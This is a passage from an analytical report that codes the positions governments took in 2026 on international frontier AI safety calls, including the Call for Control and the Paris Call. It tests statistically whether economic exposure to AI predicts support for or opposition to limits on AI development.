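- the Middle East and Asia: Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Singapore
- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- elsewhere: Canada and Australia

Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Foreign ministers signed for Türkiye, Bahrain and the UAE.

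Later counts are less certain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. Nine more soon followed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which does not name them. That makes 30 countries, or 29 if the article's starting figure of 21 includes the Commission. Leaders from 31 countries took part in a follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, but a country can attend without signing. An analyst should confirm the later names on the organisers' list before coding them.

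### The United States and China

The United States is the easiest country to code. The Irish Times reports that Trump attacked the "globalist scheme of control" in a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that the speed of progress was no reason to stop development, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. This was already American policy in February, when Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, 2026).

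Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a hotline for warning each other of high-risk AI incidents. The hotline resembles the incident reporting in the Call's second demand, but it covers only two countries, and Trump told reporters "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". The United States therefore stays at level 1.

China did not sign the Call either, and its government rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. At the Security Council on 23 September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer alignment of technical standards and a "consensus-based global governance framework". China is at level 3, alongside the countries that signed the Call, because it asked for common standards but refused to slow down, which rules out level 4.

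Fu also said every country should be free to choose its own AI products. He criticised Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. These remarks fit level 2, which the analyst should record as a possible alternative.

### Governments that stressed freedom or access

In speeches at the UN, several governments showed more concern about missing out on AI than about how fast it is developing. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main statements. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss the basic benefits of AI. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation should develop its own models to suit its own priorities. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to "surrender our technological future to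 paranoia".

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI preemptively and offered companies limited liability and tax incentives. He also opposed giving governments power over innovation in general. He does not mention international control in the quoted remarks, so Argentina belongs at level 2, with level 1 as the alternative.

Pakistan's position is the hardest to code. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix write in one place that Pakistan "backed" calls to pace frontier AI and in another that it takes them seriously. Those descriptions lead to different codes, because a government can take a proposal seriously without supporting it. Dar explicitly demanded that no small group of countries or companies control access, which fits level 2. If Dar clearly endorsed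 slower development elsewhere in the speech, Pakistan would move to level 4 and be the only government there.

Norway also comes close to level 4. In the President of the Republic of Finland's press release about the Call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre says the development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it. That would require a slowdown only if the present pace is too fast, which Støre does not quite say.

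### Governments that preferred other routes to common standards

France and the United Kingdom had not signed the Call by 24 September, but both wanted international rules. France had asked for the Security Council meeting, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for global governance of AI. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests the two countries may have wanted to lead their own initiative. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to seek a single set of global principles and standards when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027.

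France produced its own text on 9 November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It names the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on and commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results and improve early warnings of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The first six states to sign were France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined them, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

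The companies' promise to build mechanisms for interrupting their systems concerns shutting down a model that misbehaves. An analyst could mistake this for support for a pause, but the developer could keep training the model's successor. The Dutch government published the same text under a different title, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), so an analyst working from headlines might record two agreements.

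Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the Paris discussions, but Japan was not among the first six signatories. At the UN, she had pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, through which Japan and other governments wrote principles and a code of conduct for developers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that in November she supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but said that states could monitor models in different ways. Japan is therefore at level 3, with level 2 as the alternative.

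Two of the Call's signatories asked for more than it contains. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted the UN to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to its approach to climate change. Both countries stay at level 3 because neither proposed limiting development, but both would get a "yes" in the treaty column.

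### The coded positions

The table covers the governments above and the other economies in the exposure comparison.

| State | Level | Also possible | Evidence, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | | Trump, 22 September; Kratsios, 23 September | The Irish Times |
| Argentina | 2 | 1 | Milei, 23 September | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| India | 2 | | Jaishankar, September | Jahangir and Hendrix |
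| Nigeria | 2 | | Shettima, 24 September | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| Pakistan | 2 | 4 | Dar, 23 September | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| South Korea | 2 | | Lee, 22 September | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| China | 3 | 2 | Fu, 23 September | The Irish Times |
| Japan | 3 | 2 | Takaichi, 22 September and 9 November | Jahangir and Hendrix; Libnanews |
| France | 3 | | Barrot, 23 September; Paris Call, 9 November | ChannelNews; BetaKit |
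| United Kingdom | 3 | | Burnham, September and 9 November | Jahangir and Hendrix; Libnanews |
| Türkiye | 3 | | Call for Control, 21 September; Erdoğan, 22 September | President of the Republic of Finland; Jahangir and Hendrix |
| Singapore | 3 | | Call for Control, 21 September; Balakrishnan, 27 September | President of the Republic of Finland; The Irish Times |
| Norway | 3 | 4 | Call for Control and Støre, 21 September | President of the Republic of Finland |
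| Netherlands | 3 | | Call for Control, 21 September; Paris Call, 9 November | President of the Republic of Finland; BetaKit |
| Germany | 3 | | Call for Control, 21 September | President of the Republic of Finland |
| UAE | 3 | | Call for Control, 21 September | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Taiwan | Missing | | | |

Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from each speech, so a coder should read the full statements before publishing a table like this. A second person should also code them independently. The two will often agree by luck, because ten of the sixteen coded governments are at level 3. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

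Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both coders assigned the levels in the same proportions as the table, they would agree by chance on 49 per cent of governments. Agreement on 13 of the 16, or 81 per cent, would then give a kappa of only 0.63. A weighted kappa counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 4, as might happen with Pakistan, as more serious than one between neighbouring levels.

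### Silence and missing voices

A country's missing signature on the Call can mean that its government objects, prefers another forum or has not decided. Coding every non-signatory as an opponent would have grouped France with the United States, although France had written its own declaration seven weeks later. A record of a missing signature also needs a date, because some countries signed later. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists South Korea, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed at the launch, but some of the later signatories remain unnamed.

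The same caution applies to Paris. Germany signed the Call for Control but was not among the first signatories in November. Its leader was not on the French list of participants, so the missing November signature is not evidence of Germany's view.

Taiwan has no UN seat, so it could not speak in the General Assembly debate. It is also unlikely to be invited to sign the Call, since none of the 20 founding countries has formal diplomatic relations with it. Taiwan has the largest export exposure of the economies measured, so giving it a 2 because it did not speak in the debate would be a serious error in a study of exposure. Statements by its president or ministries could fill the gap, with a note that they were made in a different setting.

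### The low cost of signing

According to Reporter.gr, Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join the Call within ten minutes. Carney was already discussing AI rules with France and has proposed a global body for "technological stability", so his quick reply may reflect conviction. For other leaders, a signature may mean little more than goodwill, since the Call did not oblige any of them to pass a law or spend money.

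The Paris Call is more detailed but has the same weakness. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power.

Another column can record substantial actions, such as a law, a budget or a binding order to companies. These actions would sometimes contradict the codes. The Straits Times reports that in June 2026 the American government used export-control law to ban two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over security fears. That government rejects international control more firmly than any other, yet it took a stronger step against a frontier developer than the Call requires of any signatory. The ban applied to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

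### Several voices and changing leaders

Officials from the same government often stress different things. South Africa's president signed the Call, but three days later its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, spoke at the UN about Africa's role in writing the rules and its supplies of critical minerals. A coder who read only Lamola's speech might place South Africa at level 2, but it belongs at level 3 because the highest endorsed level counts.

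The American treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting, though the United States did not sign. Attendance is too weak a signal of the government's position to outweigh Trump's speech.

On 12 November, Norway's digitalisation minister and a British counterpart agreed to explore faster cooperation on both computing infrastructure and AI testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The two aims are compatible, but the agreement is another reason not to code Norway as a supporter of a halt.

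A code can also become outdated when a leader leaves office. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight. The Call's organisers collected endorsements from named leaders, and a successor may not feel bound by them. Each code should therefore include the speaker's name and the date. When a government changes, the analyst should add a new entry and keep the old one, so that later studies can match each position to that month's exposure figures.

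## How well exposure predicts government positions

The positions that seventeen governments took in autumn 2026 give little support to the hypothesis that governments with more to lose from a pause are more likely to oppose limits on frontier AI. Highly exposed governments were slightly more likely than the rest to back common safety rules, but small changes to the method reverse this result.

### A theory from environmental negotiations

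The hypothesis is one half of an older theory. In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta tried to explain why some states push for strict environmental treaties while others hold them back. They needed two facts about each state: how badly the pollution harms it, and how much it would have to pay to cut the pollution. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, name the four combinations:

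| | Low vulnerability to harm | High vulnerability to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of action | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of action | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with the other two types in between.

For an AI pause, economic exposure corresponds to the cost of cutting pollution, and the harm a country expects from more capable models corresponds to vulnerability. None of the four indicators measures this expected harm, so a test based on exposure alone can't distinguish draggers, which are exposed and worry little about AI, from intermediates, which are equally exposed but worry a great deal.

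The theory correctly predicted most governments' positions on protecting the ozone layer. In European talks on acid rain, it correctly predicted which governments would be pushers, but most of the others did little about sulphur emissions, whichever type the theory assigned them.

The theory's record on climate change is weaker. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta review a 1995 study by Ian Rowlands, who predicted one of three kinds of behaviour for each of 24 countries and was right about 11. Random guessing among three equally likely answers would get 8 right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven. An undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster, 2018), found that the theory's predictions were accurate about a third of the time and roughly right two-thirds of the time. If "roughly right" means within one step on a four-step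 scale, random guessing would do almost as well, at 62.5 per cent.

The predictions miss partly because governments act on the harm they perceive. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. Individual leaders matter too. A 1997 study by Kawashima, which drew on interviews about climate policy in five industrialised countries, found that political leaders had been among the most decisive factors in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan.

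Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also found that countries with pollution-control technology to sell favoured stricter rules. A country that sells AI testing or cybersecurity might favour stricter AI rules for the same reason.

### Seventeen governments in a cross-table

The coded positions cover sixteen governments, and Taiwan can be coded provisionally from a Cabinet statement. In September, reporters asked Taiwan's Cabinet whether an AI slowdown would hurt company profits and tax revenue. According to 聯合新聞網's *全球掀AI放緩論 政院：算力即國力*, the Cabinet's spokesperson cited the premier's slogan that "computing power is national power" and promised to secure Taiwan's key place in the AI supply chain. Officials mentioned Taiwan's own AI law but did not ask for international safety rules. Taiwan is therefore coded at level 2, with a note that its officials were speaking to reporters at home.

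A simple test reduces each variable to yes or no. Governments at level 3 asked for common tests, standards or incident reports. Those at levels 1 and 2 did not, and this section calls them holdouts, although only the United States rejected international control outright. A country counts as highly exposed if it has a large AI hardware industry, a stock market dominated by AI companies or a large state fund with AI assets. The exposure classifications for Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands are judgements because most of their figures are missing.

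| | Holdouts (levels 1 and 2) | Backers of common rules (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | China, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, Norway, UAE |
| Low exposure | Argentina, India, Nigeria, Pakistan | Germany, France, United Kingdom, Türkiye |

A third of the highly exposed governments are holdouts, compared with half of the others. The phi coefficient expresses this as a single number between −1 and 1:

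φ = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √[(a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d)]

- a and b are the numbers of highly exposed holdouts and backers (3 and 6).
- c and d are the same numbers for countries with low exposure (4 and 4).

Phi is −12 ÷ √5,040, or −0.17, whereas a positive value would support the hypothesis. If holding out were unrelated to exposure, chance would produce a phi at least this negative about 42 per cent of the time.

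The next table repeats the calculation with a stricter threshold and then with each indicator alone. A country meets the stricter threshold if the exposure comparison shows AI exports worth at least 10 per cent of its GDP in value-added terms, at least a third of its stock market in AI companies, or fund holdings worth at least half of its GDP.

| Measure of exposure | Highly exposed | Holdouts among them | Holdouts among the rest | Phi |
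|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any large stake | The nine above | 3 of 9 | 4 of 8 | −0.17 |
| Stricter threshold | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Norway | 3 of 4 | 4 of 13 | 0.38 |
| AI investment at least a third of growth | United States | 1 of 1 | 6 of 16 | 0.30 |
| Gross AI hardware exports at least 5% of GDP | Taiwan, South Korea, China, Singapore | 2 of 4 | 5 of 13 | 0.10 |
| AI companies at least a third of the stock market | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | 3 of 3 | 4 of 14 | 0.55 |
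| Fund AI assets at least 20% of GDP | Norway, UAE | 0 of 2 | 7 of 15 | −0.31 |

In the single-indicator rows, missing figures count as low, with two exceptions. Singapore counts as a large exporter, and the UAE's fund holdings are set at the top of their range.

Of the six measures, stock-market concentration best predicts government positions. All three countries with AI-heavy markets are holdouts, which would happen only about one time in nineteen if the seven holdouts were scattered at random. But testing six measures makes it more likely that at least one would produce a striking result by chance. The figure for the Netherlands is also missing, and ASML could put the country above the one-third threshold for an AI-heavy market, which would lower phi to 0.38.

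Fund holdings show the opposite pattern. This fits the earlier argument that a domestic industry influences a government more than foreign shares do, but the pattern is based on only two countries.

### What so few cases can show

Small coding decisions affect the result as much as the choice of indicator does. China and Japan could each be coded 2 instead of 3, and recoding both raises the main result from −0.17 to 0.06. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the governments endorsing the Paris Call, which would confirm its 3. However, NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office left Japan off its list.

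Phi also depends on which states are included. Fourteen other countries were among the first to sign the Call for Control, and few of them seem highly exposed. Adding them all as backers with low exposure raises phi to 0.16. But these states were chosen because they signed, so they add only backers to the low-exposure row, and the higher figure is partly an artefact of that choice.

Jahangir and Hendrix quote three more governments with little exposure. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access, and the Democratic Republic of Congo backed a fund to build AI capacity, so both are probably at level 2. Barbados wanted rules that every state had helped shape, which is closer to level 3. With these three included as well, phi is 0.09.

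The governments in the table are there because they spoke about AI, signed something or already appeared in the exposure comparison. Most UN members are absent, so this is not a random sample. The governments also did not all decide independently, since eight of the Call's twenty founding countries belong to the European Union, and the president of the European Commission signed too.

Even a random sample would have to be much larger, about 49 states, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true phi of 0.4 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. There may not be enough highly exposed countries for a balanced sample of that size.

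Seventeen cases are still enough to rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that exposure alone determines a government's position. Six of the nine highly exposed governments backed common rules, which they would not have done if exposure alone had decided their positions.

### The governments that do not fit

Norway, the UAE, Singapore and the Netherlands are all exposed, yet all four signed the Call. The most likely explanation is that the Call threatens very little of their income. Whether or not developers test their models before release, chip factories need ASML's machines and Norway's fund still owns its shares in Nvidia.

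The leaders themselves cited safety as their reason. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wanted to use AI for the country's benefit but said that its risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Norway's prime minister told the Norwegian outlet VG that the initiative responded to warnings from AI companies, according to Anews. In the terms of the 1994 theory, those warnings raised the harm Norway expected without changing its exposure, which would make it an intermediate rather than a dragger.

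All four countries also have a lot of money or industry tied up in AI, but none is home to a leading developer. An international institution would give them a say in decisions that the US and Chinese governments and a few companies would otherwise make. If that was their motive, they may have signed partly because of their exposure. South Korea and Taiwan are in a similar position, though. Taiwan's absence may only reflect its diplomatic isolation, so South Korea is the better test of this explanation, and it did not sign at the launch.

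Argentina and Nigeria are exceptions of the opposite kind. Neither sells much AI hardware, yet both objected to putting risks first. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the UN that government control over innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". His offer of tax incentives also suggests that he hopes to attract AI companies. The indicators don't capture that hope because they measure only what a country has now.

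Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but said it could also transform healthcare, education and farming. Nigeria's stake is the growth that better models might bring, which the indicators also do not measure.

The full theory fits these two cases better than the exposure hypothesis does. Under it, low exposure makes a country a pusher only if the country also feels vulnerable. A government that has little to lose and sees little danger should be a bystander, though Milei's speech was more hostile than a bystander's would be.

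### Other explanations

The United States, China and France are the only countries in the sample that host any of the leading model developers listed earlier. Of the three, only the United States is a holdout. France wrote the Paris Call, and its developer, Mistral, signed it. Hosting a developer therefore predicts opposition to common rules no better than exposure does. It is a better predictor of opposition to slower development, which both the American and Chinese governments rejected.

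President Trump repeatedly cited rivalry with China as a reason not to slow AI development. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times. After meeting Xi Jinping, he said that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to its rival, The Irish Times reports. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment.

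Rivalry explains these reactions better than exposure does, because a government in a race cares about its position relative to its rival. A pause that cost both countries 1 per cent of GDP could still look unacceptable to the country that feared losing its lead. But rivalry alone doesn't explain why China supports a UN framework and the United States opposes one. The simplest explanation is that China is behind, so it has more to gain from rules that bind the leader.

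South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued almost the reverse of Trump. In The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026), he says that slowing down is entirely different for a country already ahead than for one still catching up. Governments have now offered both leading and trailing as reasons not to slow down. Whether a country leads or trails therefore predicts little about its government's position unless the analyst also knows whether the limits would preserve or reduce the leader's advantage.

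**Economic interests in Washington.** Besides talking about China, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). That is close to an argument from exposure, so the United States fits the hypothesis better than the rivalry argument alone would suggest. We still can't tell whether exposure or rivalry explains his position, because both predict that he would refuse.

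Only two of the nine US allies in the table (the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) are holdouts, compared with four of the seven remaining states. If dependence on Washington had simply led allies to follow the United States, they should have been holdouts.

Dependence may matter more when the United States makes a specific request. Taiwan plans to align its export controls on advanced chips and AI servers with American ones and to criminalise unauthorised shipments to China. Its economy minister attributed part of this to commitments in a trade agreement with the United States, according to The Insider's *Тайвань сделает уголовным преступлением вывоз ИИ-чипов в Китай*. If a future American government asked Taiwan to help enforce a limit on computing power, Taiwan might agree despite having the largest export exposure in the sample.

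**Fear of losing access.** In June the American government restricted an advanced Anthropic model. Ha Jung-woo, who leads South Korea's national AI strategy council as standing vice-chair, warned that such controls could return at any time and said the country must keep building its own capabilities (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). South Korea already has a project to build national models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the leading ones. The government is also considering a separate frontier programme (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

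A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes the same problem for other mid-sized economies, which can adopt foreign models and risk losing access to them, or limit their use and risk falling behind. The memo recommends that these countries pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. A government with such a plan has a reason to resist a pause until its own models have caught up, even if it sells no chips.

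Fear of losing access fits the positions of South Korea, India and Pakistan well, but the coding scale makes the fit look better than it is. A government is coded at level 2 if it mainly asks for access or national freedom, so the code partly measures concern about access. An independent measure would be better, such as the share of a country's AI use that relies on American models. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the Call's signatories tried to reassure worried governments by promising oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

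Governments can support rules more easily when their countries' companies already have to follow similar ones. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, which may have made it easy for Germany and the Netherlands to sign the Call. The United States has no law specifically on AI safety and is the firmest opponent. But Taiwan is a holdout even though it has an AI law, which sets out seven principles and gives ministries two years to write detailed rules. Causation could also run the other way, since governments that worry about AI are more likely to have regulated it.

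Testing whether public opinion helps predict government positions would require comparable polls for all seventeen countries. The American case shows that opinion does not translate directly into policy. According to The Straits Times, public feeling about AI and data centres was souring before the midterm elections and lawmakers were under growing pressure to act, but Trump hardened his position.

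**Individual leaders.** A government's position can change much faster than the structure of its economy. At a Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries signed a declaration on AI, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. China and India signed, but the United Kingdom did not. By late 2026 the United Kingdom, under a different prime minister, wanted a single set of global standards, while India defended each nation's right to shape its own AI. The comparison is loose because the documents were different, but neither country's modest exposure obviously explains the change.

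None of these predictors sorts all seventeen governments correctly. A statistical model could combine several, but with eight explanations and seventeen cases it would fit almost any pattern.

### Why an exposed state might want a slowdown

Exposed economies might prefer an orderly slowdown because they gain most if it prevents an accident that would end the boom. The hypothesis leaves out this possibility by assuming that more exposure means more opposition to a slowdown.

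A simple formula shows when this would happen:

Net gain from slowing = p × (c × E + D) − s × E

- E is AI-dependent income as a share of GDP.
- s is the part of that income the country loses because of the slowdown.
- c is the part it would lose in a crash set off by an AI accident.
- D is the accident's other damage, as a share of GDP.
- p is how much the slowdown lowers the probability of the accident.

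The table compares a country as exposed as Taiwan, where E is 22 per cent, with one where E is 2 per cent. The value of c is 18 per cent, which is the loss in Bloomberg's crash scenario as a share of Taiwan's AI export income. The other values are assumptions. D is 5 per cent of GDP, p is ten percentage points, and s is 1 per cent for a mild slowdown and 10 per cent for a halt to training.

| | Very exposed country | Slightly exposed country |
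|---|---|---|
| Mild slowdown | Gains 0.7% of GDP | Gains 0.5% of GDP |
| Halt to training | Loses 1.3% of GDP | Gains 0.3% of GDP |

The very exposed country should support a mild slowdown more strongly than the less exposed one, but only the very exposed country should oppose a halt. Exposure increases support when s is smaller than p × c (1.8 per cent here) and reduces it when s is larger. A single correlation between exposure and "support for limits" therefore has no clear meaning unless every government was responding to limits of similar cost.

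The argument depends on p being positive. A slowdown might cause the crash it was meant to prevent, because investors have priced AI shares for rapid growth. Chip shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, although other news also contributed to the fall. A government that expected a slowdown to frighten investors would have good reason to oppose even a mild one.

Taiwan's government does not seem to want this kind of insurance. On Friday 30 October, the main American index of chip shares fell 7.2 per cent, and foreign investors sold a record net $31.8 billion of Taiwanese shares that month. ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en la solidez de sus empresas frente a caída global* (2026) reports that Yeh Chun-hsien, the minister who heads the National Development Council, thought the correction was unlikely to undermine Taiwan's suppliers because their backlog of AI orders would last until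 at least the end of 2027. A minister has an obvious reason to calm investors, but if Yeh believed this, the government would see little benefit in slowing down to avoid a crash.

Norway has been more open about the danger. It is one of the two governments that launched the Call, and its fund managers publish a stress test for an AI crash. However, Norway's prime minister gave safety as his reason for launching the Call, so linking that decision to the fund is speculation.

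### Cheap statements and costly limits

Signing the Call required almost nothing of governments, and signing the Paris Call required little more. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such agreements fail without regulators to follow them up. Canada signed both while putting $1.6 billion into the Canadian AI developer Cohere. A government can support common safety rules and also pay for larger models, so its signature is weak evidence of how it would vote on a halt.

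Sprinz and Vaahtoranta make a similar distinction between signing a treaty and complying with it. They expect signatories with low costs and high vulnerability to comply fully or even do more than the treaty requires, and those with high costs and low vulnerability to comply little or not at all. By that reasoning, exposure should predict what governments do after signing, even if it did not predict which governments signed.

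A first check counts the governments that explicitly rejected slower development, instead of those that asked for common rules. The clear cases are the United States, China and South Korea, which are three of the nine highly exposed governments. None of the other eight governments is a clear case. With this measure, phi rises from −0.17 to 0.44. If the three were picked at random from all 17 governments, they would all be in the exposed group about one time in eight.

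That is better for the hypothesis but still weak evidence. Journalists are more likely to ask exposed governments about a slowdown, as they did in Taipei. Hsiao also reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. If those governments included Germany and France, and the analyst treated rejecting a halt as rejecting a slowdown, the count would be three of nine against two of eight, and phi would fall to about 0.1.

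The reasons governments gave are also ambiguous. Bae said South Korea could not afford to slow down because it was catching up. Bloomberg, not Bae, pointed to the gains Samsung and SK Hynix have made from the data-centre boom, in a report carried by Shorouk News' *نائب رئيس وزراء كوريا الجنوبية*. A minister may prefer to talk about national competitiveness rather than two companies' profits, but the record doesn't show which mattered more. If the chip-industry sources Liu quotes are right that demand will keep rising despite calls for a slowdown, Korean exporters had little to fear from a mild one.

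Taiwan's planned export controls are a small test of whether a government will take a position that costs it money. Taiwan is the most exposed economy in the sample, and the controls would give up some of its sales of AI hardware. American officials estimate that Nvidia equipment worth billions of dollars has reached China illegally over several years, while Taiwan exports about $720 billion of electronics and communication goods a year. The controls suggest that an exposed government will accept a small loss to keep a powerful partner satisfied, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a large one.

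A vote on a binding cap on the world's AI computing power would be a much better test. At the loss rates assumed for the invented chip exporter, a cap at today's level would cost Taiwan about 15 per cent of GDP in the first year and South Korea about 8 per cent. If all twelve of its fund's main AI holdings became worthless, Norway's government would have to cut its spending by only about 2 per cent of mainland GDP a year. The theory therefore predicts that South Korea would resist the cap, and that Taiwan would too if it had a vote. Norway could still support it. The Netherlands should be more reluctant about a cap than it was about the Call, since ASML's orders depend on chipmakers expanding.

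An analyst should write down such predictions before governments take their positions, along with the exposure threshold and the rules for coding abstentions. The analyst should also record any compensation, because Sprinz and Vaahtoranta point out that payments can change a reluctant state's position. A South Korean vote for a cap would mean something different if richer countries had agreed to cover half the loss than if Seoul had accepted all of it.
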